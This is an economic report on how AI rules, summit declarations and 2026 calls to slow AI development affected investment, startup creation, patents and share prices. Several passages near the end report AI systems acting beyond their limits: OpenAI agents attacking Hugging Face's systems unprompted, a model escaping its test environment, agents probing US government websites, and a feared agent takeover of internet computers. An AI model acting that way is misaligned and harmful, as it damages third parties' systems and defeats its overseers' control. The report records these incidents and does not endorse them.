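Investing now would make money on average, but waiting is worth more than four times as much, so the company waits. Now suppose the government settles on a rule that makes the product worth €104 million. This is slightly less than the €105 million the company expected on average, but the company invests at once because it no longer gains anything by waiting. If the government had chosen the strict rule instead, the company would have cancelled the product, so clear rules bring forward decisions to cancel as well as decisions to invest.

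Waiting is less attractive when competitors don't wait. If the year's delay reduced the product's value by €40 million, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × (110 − 100) ÷ 1.1, or about €4.5 million, and the company would invest immediately despite its doubts. A frontier developer with close rivals is probably in this position, so clearer rules may speed up its investment less than, say, a hospital supplier's.

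Governments often create the uncertainty about rules that they later remove. The AI Act proposal started more than two years of negotiation, during which nobody knew what the final duties would be. A study that begins with the final agreement could therefore find that rules encourage investment, when the agreement only brought back some of the investment that the earlier uncertainty had discouraged. Delaying the rules can make companies uncertain again. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research institute Funcas, argues that announcing strict rules and then delaying them would undermine the EU's credibility as a rule-setter. Companies that prepared early would have spent money that slower competitors saved, and they might wait next time.

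Finally, rules can favour companies that can already comply. Much of the cost is fixed, since a product needs roughly the same legal review and documentation whether it has a hundred customers or a million. If this costs €400,000 a year, a startup that earns €2 million spends 20% of its revenue on it, while a company that earns €10 billion spends 0.004%. The large company may gain customers and expand while investment in the whole industry falls.

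### Share prices around announcements

An IMF working paper, *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), supports the idea that some companies gain an advantage. In its event study of the Commission's April 2021 proposal, firms that had both a deeper presence in the EU and faster hiring of AI staff earned higher returns than others. The economists attribute this to "jurisdictional capital", meaning experience with EU regulation that helps a firm deal with the new law.

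Several details fit that explanation. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI, where the Act imposes the most requirements, and for firms with compliance experience. Size, foreign exposure and lobbying did not explain it. Firms with a strong EU presence and growing AI work also increased the share of their revenue earned in the EU when their peers had less presence there. The effect also depends on the combination of EU presence and AI hiring. Good news about AI in the same week would have lifted firms that were quickly hiring AI staff everywhere, while good news about the European economy would have lifted firms with EU operations whether or not they hired AI staff.

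But the finding is about differences between firms. If the proposal lowered every firm's share price but affected experienced firms least, those firms would still show higher relative returns. The finding is therefore compatible with less AI investment overall.

*Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (Kris Shen, 2025), a study of American shares, found a loss for the companies most involved in AI. It sorted companies into five groups by how often AI terms came up in their calls with financial analysts. The table compares the shares of the most exposed group with those of the least exposed group over the ten trading days after each of four events. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to arise by chance.

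| Event | Return of most exposed minus least exposed | t-statistic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Donald Trump wins the presidency, November 2016 | −0.75% | −0.89 |
| Joe Biden wins the presidency, November 2020 | −0.27% | −0.45 |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT, November 2022 | +1.49% | 2.72 |
| Biden signs an executive order on AI, October 2023 | −1.84% | −2.49 |

The elections changed the general outlook for regulation but had no clear effect on this difference. After the executive order, which concerned AI directly, the most exposed companies fell behind. Kris Shen interprets this as the cost of expected regulation.

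Other events in the same period could also explain the 1.84% gap. The ten trading days, from 31 October to 13 November 2023, included the Bletchley summit and OpenAI's first developer conference. American shares also rallied strongly in early November as worries about interest rates eased, and companies that rarely talk about AI may have gained more from this than their usual sensitivity to the market implies. Companies with similar AI exposure tend to rise and fall together, so it would help to know how often a gap this large appears over ten ordinary trading days.

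The gap shrank when Shen left out the largest fifth of companies, so big companies seem to have lost the most. This may still fit the idea that rules help established firms, because the order aimed some of its firmest duties at developers of the largest models, who had to tell the government about their safety tests. The AI Act spread its duties much more widely, so a small supplier of recruitment software had as much reason to worry about it as Google did. Which companies gain from a rule probably depends on whom it targets as well as on which companies can comply most easily.

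Even if the order caused the fall, it did not visibly reduce spending. Hyperscaler capital expenditure rose 56% in the following year. Investors may have expected somewhat lower profits from AI without expecting companies to build less.

Keil, Martin and Schiereck (2026), in *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, found that references to EU rules such as the AI Act made no significant difference to how investors reacted to companies' AI announcements. They examined 526 announcements made between 2015 and 2024 by members of the STOXX Europe 600, an index of large European companies. The average abnormal return over three days was −0.176%, a loss of about €18 million for a company worth €10 billion. Investors reacted less negatively when the company named a specific technology or worked with AI specialists, and after the release of ChatGPT.

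This is weak evidence about the effect of the rules themselves. The events studied were company announcements, and investors had usually known about the Act for months or years by the time a company mentioned it. Companies also choose when to mention regulation. A firm might mention the Act to reassure investors about a product that already looks risky, which could hide a benefit of the rules, or because it has a good compliance plan, which could hide a cost. The study does suggest that investors in large European companies cared more about whether an AI project looked sensible than about whether the company mentioned EU law.

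### News about AI rules as a source of risk

In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), Yanhui Shen (a different economist from Kris Shen) used a decade of news instead of a single date. Shen searched 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that contained both an AI term and a risk term. Shen used a statistical model to group these articles into recurring topics, then matched the topics to the risk categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of possible harms from AI. Four categories had enough matching news to use: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm.

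For each category, Shen built a daily news factor that rises when the newspaper publishes more on the subject than its recent coverage would predict. Shen then estimated each share's beta, which is its sensitivity to these surprises, and simulated an investor who every month bought the fifth of shares with the highest betas and sold the fifth with the lowest. Economists call a risk "priced" if investors demand a reward for holding shares that are sensitive to it. If the risk from a certain kind of news is priced, this portfolio should earn extra returns over time.

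Only the misinformation factor passed the test. Its portfolio earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than standard models of returns predicted, or about 6–7% a year. A second method, which estimates the reward across several thousand individual shares, gave a positive and significant result in all 30 versions Shen tried. The result also held in the years before ChatGPT.

Other numbers in the study are less convincing. Before adjustment for standard risks, the portfolio's return was 0.429% a month, which is not statistically significant (t = 1.52). Shen made 75 estimates of the adjusted return with different settings, and only 24 were significant, most of them by a lenient standard. The betas were also unstable. In the month after the sorting, the gap in sensitivity between the top and bottom groups was only about 5% of the gap Shen had used to sort them, so the betas evidently measured mostly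 noise.

The study's misinformation factor is relevant to governance because it is based on a single topic covering elections, government policy, AI regulation and online platforms. Its peaks coincide with the development and passage of the AI Act, Biden's executive order, the Bletchley Declaration and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen concludes that a rise in the factor tends to mean clearer AI policy. On this reading, shares with high betas on the factor do well when policy becomes clearer and badly when it becomes less certain, and investors want a reward for taking that risk.

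Shen reached this interpretation after seeing the results. Shen did predict beforehand that misinformation was the category most likely to be priced, partly because it could lead governments to act, but did not commit to a mechanism. The interpretation has some indirect support, because the companies with high betas were growing their assets faster than other companies. Shen connects this with a 2016 study by Gulen and Ion, who found that American companies invest less when policy uncertainty is high. Companies that invest heavily would then have the most to gain from clearer policy.

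The factor could equally be read as a measure of doubt. It counts articles and the space they give to a topic, whatever their tone, so a new proposal, a delay and a repeal could all raise it. Yanhui Shen says Biden's order helped to clarify policy, while Kris Shen treats it as bad news for AI companies. A factor that separated articles about settled rules from articles about disputed ones could show which of them is right.

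Even if the policy-clarity reading is correct, the 0.49–0.57% is the average extra return over many months from holding one group of shares instead of another, not the gain in share prices from an announcement. Betas ranged from about −0.045 in the bottom group to +0.047 in the top group, so the same news went with gains for some shares and losses for others. Shen also matched each day's news with returns on the following trading day, so an immediate jump in prices would not show up. These results don't show whether AI shares rose or fell when the Bletchley Declaration came out.

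A priced risk could still affect investment through the cost of capital. If investors demand an extra 6% a year from a company because it is exposed to AI policy, the company has to reject projects it would otherwise fund. Between 2009 and 2024, shares in large companies that talk a lot about AI earned 0.67–0.99% a month more than standard models predicted, which Kris Shen attributes to regulatory risk. But most of the estimates became statistically insignificant under a method designed to account for missing risk factors. AI also did far better in those years than most people expected, and a run of good surprises would look the same in the data.

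### Startups and patents

Startup creation is closer to investment than share prices are, and by this measure the AI Act looks more harmful. A student thesis used Crunchbase, a commercial database, to compare more than 55,000 AI startups in the EU and the United States from 2005 to 2023. After the Act was announced in April 2021, AI startup creation in the EU fell significantly relative to the United States. The result held in several checks, including comparisons with other countries. The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, had only a slight and temporary effect in the same data.

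The timing makes the cause hard to establish. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the EU proposed the AI Act and set off a wave of new companies around San Francisco, close to the developers whose models they used. This would have opened a gap between the EU and the United States even without the Act. If the gap had already been wide by the autumn of 2022, the Act would be a better explanation. Databases such as Crunchbase also add many companies years after their founding, and a longer delay for European companies would look like a recent fall in their numbers.

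Healthcare AI shows no comparable break. Over a six-year period, the Act's announcement brought no sustained and significant change in device approvals or patents. The same was true of venture funding, except for a difference in averages in one source. Medical devices already faced strict safety rules, so the Act may have added relatively little to what these companies had to do.

In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a London School of Economics discussion paper, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) used 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to compare patent growth in the fields that EU laws covered. They then repeated the comparison using only patents that involved several countries, which they treated as a sign of quality.

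| Law and type of patent | EU, all | US, all | EU, international only | US, international only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act: core AI | +97.9% | +78.6% | +126.7% | +104.9% |
| GDPR: privacy technology | +22.6% | +47.4% | +70.9% | +44.2% |

The figures for AI compare the average of 2016–2020 with 2021 alone. Data from 2021 can show very little about the Act's effect, because the Commission published its proposal in April of that year and many inventions in the year's applications must have come from research already under way. AI patents outside the EU and the United States grew even faster, by 102.3%.

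Tomić and Dragičević also compared the EU with a "synthetic EU", a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match the EU's earlier record in AI patents. The United States made up half of the mix, with smaller shares from Britain, South Korea and Switzerland. In 2021, AI's share of patents was 3.8 percentage points higher in the real EU than in the synthetic one. They then repeated the comparison for each of the 11 other countries in the pool, as if that country had proposed the law. Differences like the EU's were common (p = 0.583), so the comparison provides no clear evidence that the proposal helped or harmed AI patenting.

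Their paper also suggests that companies responded to years of signals from Brussels before the proposal, such as the 2018 AI strategy and the 2019 ethics guidelines. A running count of 17 EU policy documents tracks AI patents much better than the date of the Act does. But AI patents were rising steeply in those years for many reasons, so almost any rising count would have tracked them well.

The EU also introduced subsidies alongside the Act, including the €43 billion Chips Act. Regulation and subsidies rose so closely together in the data that the economists could not separate their effects, so the patent results reflect the combination of rules and public funding.

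One estimate, based on data from 33 countries from 2005 to 2023, is that regulation explains only about 2% of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States. It uses a general index of how strictly countries regulate their product markets. The index does not measure AI rules, and most of the period came before the AI Act. The estimate makes it less likely that regulation in general is the main reason Europe spends less on research, but it cannot show whether the AI Act discouraged a particular kind of investment after 2021.

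The startup and patent results could both be right. Large companies and universities apply for many patents, while a new startup may have none for years. If the Act discouraged founders but had little effect on large research laboratories, startup creation would fall while patents kept growing, consistent with the advantage to experienced firms. The international patents in the table may reflect the same pattern, since companies with inventors in several countries tend to be large.

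Comparisons with the United States will also understate the Act's total effect if American companies bear some of its costs. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) describes data from the Thomson Reuters Foundation on 2,973 companies worldwide. Of those that cite the Act in their disclosures, 47% are headquartered outside the EU.

### Two other European laws

The EU's earlier digital laws have been in force for longer, or affect a narrower group of companies, which makes their effects somewhat easier to isolate. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, studied venture deals from 2014 to 2019 with a triple-difference design:

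effect = (change in data-heavy industries − change in other industries, in Europe) − (the same difference in the United States)

The first bracket removes anything that affected all European startups, such as a weak economy. The second removes anything that affected data-heavy industries on both continents, leaving a change specific to data-heavy European startups.

Funding rounds in these industries that involved American investors but no EU investors fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups. Established American investors also became less likely to lead a group of investors or invest alone, even after the economists allowed for how active each investor was in those roles. In the rounds that went ahead, the lead investor tended to be closer to the startup. This makes sense if the law made startups harder to judge from a distance. An investor in California would need to know whether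 a German health app could legally use its own data, which a local partner could find out more easily.

Such a careful design was necessary because raw deal counts don't isolate the GDPR's effect. In the chart in NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), American investors' deals in EU startups fell from around 80 a month to 50, while their deals at home rose from 200 in 2014 to about 350 after the GDPR. But EU investors also made fewer deals after the GDPR, in American startups as well as European ones, so something besides the burden on European startups probably contributed to the decline.

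The 19.2% figure also covers only one kind of deal, and some American investors may have invested alongside EU investors instead of staying away. It counts small and very large rounds equally, so it does not measure how much money European startups lost in total.

By contrast, the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation raised quarterly venture funding for European crypto startups by 7–9%, according to a master's thesis, *The Impact of Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation on Venture Capital Funding* (Soares, 2026). The thesis compared startups that the law covers with similar companies in California, Hong Kong and Singapore from 2021 to mid-2025. Late-stage funding rose by 14–17%, and early-stage funding did not change significantly.

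The comparison places also regulated crypto in these years. American regulators sued several large crypto companies in 2023, and Hong Kong introduced its own licences for trading platforms the same year. If investors left California because of the lawsuits, Europe would look better by comparison even if it had not become more attractive. The data also begin after the Commission proposed the law in September 2020, so the thesis cannot measure how investors responded to the first announcement. Crypto funding boomed and collapsed during the period, which makes an effect of 7–9% hard to measure reliably.

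### Why the two laws seem to have opposite effects

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Jin and colleagues counted a certain kind of deal with American investors, whereas Soares measured the amount of money from all investors. If American investors made fewer deals on their own while European funds made larger ones, Jin's count could fall and Soares's total could rise under the same law.

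The legal starting point probably matters more. Before the GDPR, a European startup could collect and use personal data under looser rules, and the law mainly added duties and the threat of large fines. Crypto companies started with rules that differed between countries and some doubt about whether banks and large investors would deal with them. The new law cost them money, but it also opened a larger market by giving them a licence that is valid across the EU.

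The results for late-stage companies fit this account. A company that already has customers can use an EU-wide licence immediately and has the money to apply for one. For two founders with a prototype, the licence is a distant expense. The same pattern would appear if the law favoured larger companies, and the evidence in the thesis is not enough to show which explanation is right.

The AI Act partly resembles both laws. Most AI products were already legal in Europe, and the Act mainly adds duties for their makers, as the GDPR did. But hospitals, banks and public authorities may hesitate to buy an AI system whose legal position is unclear, and a supplier that can show it meets the Act's requirements could sell to them more easily. The Act may therefore discourage investment in consumer apps and encourage it in medical software. The average effect on investment across all AI companies could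 be near zero even if both effects were large. If the Act does reduce investment, the European Commission's subsidies could also hide some of the damage.

Summit declarations and voluntary pledges carry no fines and require no licences, so they should affect costs and market access less than either law. They could still change what investors expect from future laws. A pledge that makes a strict law look less likely may please investors, while a declaration that every large country signs may worry them.

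### What this says about frontier developers

Hardly any of these studies observed a frontier developer directly. OpenAI and Anthropic were private, and Google's share price also depends on advertising. Most of the thousands of companies in the startup samples build products on models that others have trained. If there were fewer such companies, frontier developers would lose some customers, but not the chips or researchers they need for their next model.

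Counting deals is an especially unhelpful way to measure how rules affect AI investment. Very large funding rounds make up so much of American AI investment that a law could stop hundreds of small ones without visibly changing the total. Conversely, if a new rule kept one frontier developer from raising $30 billion, the loss would not appear in studies of startup creation.

The valuations set in a frontier developer's own funding rounds would be a better measure, but these rounds are rare and take weeks or months to negotiate. A rise in valuation between two rounds may reflect a new model, higher revenue or a change in the law, and outsiders have no daily share price to help them separate these effects.

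The share prices of listed companies provide some information about private AI developers. Borri and colleagues studied releases from five frontier developers, three of which (Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI) were not publicly traded. Investors evidently use news about these developers to value related listed companies. Researchers could check whether those companies' share prices also respond when governments announce rules for frontier models.

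Such a test would still not show how the rule affected the developers. If a new licensing law delayed the next generation of models, Nvidia might sell fewer chips and its shares might fall. A software company that had feared competition from those models would have more time to adapt, and its shares might rise. The average price of AI shares could stay unchanged even though the law had slowed frontier development considerably.

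## Warnings and public calls to slow down

Some governance announcements are warnings that AI is becoming dangerous, or appeals to build it more slowly, and include no rule or investment pledge. They often come from people who run AI companies. If they work as intended, they delay new models and may reduce investment. Some critics suspect they have the opposite effect, because they also advertise how powerful AI is.

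### How a warning could attract investment

Someone who warns that AI could soon overpower humanity is also predicting that AI could soon be very capable. Listeners who believe this may conclude that such a system could do a great deal of profitable work. The advertising effect is the extra investment or competition that results when they act on that conclusion.

Suppose an AI company costs $100 million to start and would be worth $5 billion if it succeeded. An investor who gives it a 1% chance of success values it at $50 million and declines to invest. If a warning persuades the investor that the chance is 3%, the expected value rises to $150 million and the investment looks attractive. The warning may also convince the investor that AI is dangerous, but most of the harm would fall on other people, and the investor would suffer their own share anyway if someone else built the system.

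Other listeners act out of fear. Someone who thinks dangerous AI will arrive regardless may start a company so that a careful developer builds it first. Existing developers then face a new competitor, whatever the founder's motive.

Warnings also deter people from working at AI companies. Sunil (2026) reports in *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* that a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because neither it nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. People who decide against joining an AI company because of a warning seldom leave a record of it, whereas founders explain their motives in essays and interviews. The documented cases therefore probably overstate the advertising effect relative to deterrence.

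### DeepMind and OpenAI

The best-known claim that warnings about AI have sped up its development comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do. Yudkowsky, an American writer, has argued for two decades that such a system could kill everyone. Altman credited him with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

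*Ego, Fear and Money* (New York Times, 2023) reports that Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010. Thiel's firm then invested £1.4 million in DeepMind. But Thiel was already funding Yudkowsky's institute, and the founders had a plan before they met him. Without the introduction, they might have started later or with less money, but this was a meeting with a rich enthusiast rather than a warning that backfired.

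OpenAI is a clearer case because documents survive from before the company existed. In a February 2015 blog post, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That May, he emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so someone other than Google should develop it first. The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman had no AI company to promote when he wrote it, so it is better evidence of his motives than most founders' recollections are of theirs. Musk was also worried, and in 2014 he had recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI.

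Fears about AI raised less money for OpenAI than its launch suggested. Its founders announced $1 billion in pledges in December 2015, but the company later said that Musk had given less than $45 million and other donors more than $90 million. These donations helped pay for a small laboratory, which attracted much larger sums from commercial investors such as Microsoft from 2019 onwards.

Powerful language models would probably have appeared without OpenAI. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. But Google had shown little hurry to sell a chatbot, and it was slow to speed up its building even after ChatGPT's release. Without OpenAI, the investment boom could have started months or even years later if no other company had released a similar product. OpenAI is therefore the strongest case for the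 claim that fear of AI accelerated its development, although nobody can measure by how much.

Altman's remark adds little evidence for this. He made it more than seven years after OpenAI was founded, joking that Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the company, might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. Yudkowsky was also only one of several people warning about AI at the time.

### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that he joined the field in 2014 because recent progress had convinced him that AI would be the best way to speed up medical research. He was not responding to a warning. Concern about the risks came later and affected the kind of company he wanted to run. He and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021.

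Anthropic's plan was to build AI carefully and push competitors to copy its safety practices, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He says that recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular practice often told the companies they had turned down why, and that those companies then became more interested in the practice. But he acknowledges that the strategy works better for a leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

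The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He does not think the safety improvements justify the race towards superintelligence, because he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate.

People worried about AI also supplied much of Anthropic's early money. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Tallinn, a founder of Skype, had helped set up the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the crypto exchange FTX and a large donor to work on AI risk, led a $580 million round in 2022. Some of these investors surely hoped for a profit too. The two rounds raised $704 million in total, less than 1% of what Anthropic raised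 on the stock market in November 2026.

If the founders had not started Anthropic, they would probably have kept building frontier models, since several of them had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI. Their departure barely changed the total amount of talent at first, but OpenAI lost skilled people and gained a close competitor, which may have made it move faster later.

### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk. No frontier developer announced such a pause. Musk introduced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

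Musk cannot have got the idea for xAI from the letter's warning, although the company launched as a competitor within four months of it. He had registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March, and the letter is dated 22 March.

At xAI's launch, Musk said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would build it himself. Altman reasoned similarly in 2015. Musk also had commercial reasons. ChatGPT had shown that the market was large, he had fallen out with OpenAI's leaders, and he had recently bought Twitter, whose posts could serve as training data. Given his money and his appetite for new companies, he might well have started xAI even if he had not feared AI. Some critics suspected that he signed the letter to gain time to catch up.

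There is also no sign that the letter drew in other investors in 2023, when private AI investment worldwide and hyperscaler spending both fell. Both rose steeply in 2024, but demand for chatbots explains the rise better than the letter, which most companies ignored.

The letter's failure to slow anyone is also weak evidence that later appeals will fail. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had. He thinks researchers in 2026 could make good use of extra time.

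### The call of 12 September 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on nuclear arms control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control, because several leading developers in several countries would have to agree.

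In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he doubted that Anthropic's call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Anthropic's own statements gave some grounds for doubt. When the company loosened its safety policy, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026).

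The subject became more urgent over the summer, when a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, without instructions to do so, attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Coxon resigned in the second week of September. 凤凰网科技's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's, adds that the Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger then put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%.

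Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September, giving two reasons for slowing down. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that within 6–12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over huge numbers of computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

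His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

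Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, also backed the call. Their support made the essay more surprising to investors than the June proposal, because a slowdown looks more plausible when competitors endorse it.

The essay could also have worked as an advertisement, since Amodei told readers that AI was improving drastically faster while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. He noted that people accuse the company of hype when it talks about risks. Investors who believed him had reason to expect both slower development and more valuable products.

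### Monday's share prices

Stock markets opened on 14 September after a weekend of this news. The table combines closing and daily moves from Sunil and The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) with New York morning prices from Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026).

| Company | Role in AI | Change | Time |
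| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −3.3% | close |
| AMD | AI chips | −4% | day |
| Micron | memory chips | about −5% | day |
| SK Hynix | memory chips | more than −6% | close |
| ASML | chipmaking machines | −6% | day |
| SoftBank | investor in OpenAI | −10% or −13%, depending on the report | day |
| Alphabet | hyperscaler and frontier developer | almost +2% | morning |
| Microsoft | hyperscaler | +1.6% | morning |
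| Meta | hyperscaler and AI developer | about +1.4% | morning |
| Amazon | hyperscaler | about −1.6% | morning |

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that slower AI progress could help cloud companies' cash flow but hurt Nvidia. If AI keeps improving fast, cloud companies must keep building data centres to meet demand. If progress slows, they can stop building and collect revenue from their existing data centres. Their capital expenditure would fall and their cash flow would rise, as happened when Amazon cut back warehouse construction after the pandemic. Nvidia would lose because its sales come from other companies' capital expenditure.

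Dan Ives, another technology analyst, doubted that spending was at risk. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta, software companies and other model developers could use the time to catch up. Under either explanation, Meta's shares would rise, but only Luria's requires the hyperscalers to spend less.

Ives also pointed out that China was not slowing down. Over the same weekend, the Chinese developer Z.AI raised $5 billion. Raising that much usually takes more than a day to prepare, so Amodei's essay almost certainly did not cause it. But it does show that a competitor outside any American agreement could still raise billions.

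Nvidia's fall was less remarkable than the headlines suggest. Yahoo Finance put the company's β at about 2.1 in mid-2025, based on five years of monthly returns against the S&P 500. The News International reports that a fund tracking the Nasdaq, an American index with many technology companies, fell 0.5%. Using that as the market's return, and setting α to zero:

abnormal return = −3.3% − (2.1 × −0.5%) = −2.25%

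CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reports a larger Nasdaq fall of 1%, which would shrink the abnormal return to −1.2%. The β comes from an earlier period and a different index. A β against the Nasdaq would probably be lower, and at 1.5 the two abnormal returns would be −2.55% and −1.8%. If Nvidia's daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1.5%, as assumed earlier for a typical AI share, all of these results are within two standard deviations of zero.

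The evidence for the whole chip industry is stronger. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, was down almost 6% on Monday morning. If the market fell by 1%, the index would need an implausibly high β of about 6 for ordinary market sensitivity to explain its drop. Something was affecting chip companies in particular, although some of them, such as AMD, which was down 5–6% in the morning, recovered part of their losses during the day.

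There was other bad news that day. Roytburg reports that Brent crude rose above $108 a barrel because of attacks in the Middle East, that the yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5%, and that investors increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. Higher rates reduce the present value of distant profits, which hurts fast-growing companies most. They also raise borrowing costs for the smaller cloud companies that build data centres with debt. South Korea and Japan import nearly all their oil, so the higher oil price could explain part of the fall there.

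The oil and interest-rate news does not easily explain why Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose while chipmakers fell, or why SoftBank, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, fell by at least 10% while the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC lost 1.2%. The call to slow down probably did move share prices, mostly by shifting value between companies. But nobody can say how much of the fall it caused without separating its effect from that of the oil and interest-rate news.

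The hyperscalers' gains also need careful interpretation. 凤凰网科技 reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet were all slightly down before the American market opened, so the split that Luria explained had appeared within a few hours. President Trump's reaction makes the day's share movements even harder to interpret. He rejected the calls for regulation and described the fears as a hoax, which made a compulsory slowdown less likely and may have helped chip shares recover.

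### The antitrust suit

Competitors who agree to restrict what they produce can break antitrust law, even if they have a good reason. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's renamed AI business. The subscribers claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

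Public statements of support are weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed plan or a joint timetable. The legal risk would grow if the companies agreed on common limits, as Amodei proposed. He acknowledged in his essay that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said safety work does not need to wait for a waiver.

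In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of those who answered its question opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies share test results or describe their safety methods, but it might not be enough to protect an agreement to delay products.

Fear of a lawsuit could discourage developers from agreeing to slow down together, leaving each to slow down alone or not at all. Such an agreement would let a cautious company slow down without falling behind its competitors.

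### What changed by December

Luria's prediction about spending had not come true by late October. When the hyperscalers reported results about six weeks after the call to slow down, Alphabet and Amazon kept their spending plans for the year, and Microsoft lowered its plan only because suppliers were late. Most of the money for 2026 was already committed to chips and buildings, so 2027 plans will be a better test of the call's effect.

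Anthropic, the company that had called most prominently for slower development, had no trouble raising money. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that its share sale in November raised $81 billion, the most of any initial public offering on record. That is more than half of all private AI investment worldwide in 2024.

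This fits the advertising effect, but preparations for the sale began before the essay. Sunil's article links to a 13 September report that Nvidia was considering a $10 billion investment in the offering. Investors also had strong evidence of Anthropic's commercial success that was unrelated to its warnings. Separating the effect of the warnings from the effect of that evidence would require knowing what investors would have paid if Amodei had kept quiet.

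Another governance announcement sent Anthropic's shares up 15.9% on 30 November. Amodei said in an essay that day that the company would start the initial training of its next models in January instead of November, a delay of six weeks or more. Investors may have liked the caution, or taken the essay as a sign that very capable models were coming.

An event study cannot establish what caused the price rise, because Anthropic's shares had traded on only six earlier days, too few to estimate α and β reliably. Newly listed shares also swing widely without any news. The price rise is therefore a poor basis for telling other developers that investors reward restraint.

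OpenAI had started slowing some of its work before Amodei's call. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed test environment. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites, and within hours it paused training of its latest models. This was its second halt in three months, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

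The incidents explain both pauses more directly than the public calls do. The September call may still have made a pause less embarrassing or less risky for OpenAI. A company has less reason to fear losing customers during a short halt if its closest competitor has just promised to be more careful.

Anthropic's delay is easier to connect with the call because Amodei presented it as a step in the same plan. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident or credible fear of one prompted the delay. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft and to improve its alignment.

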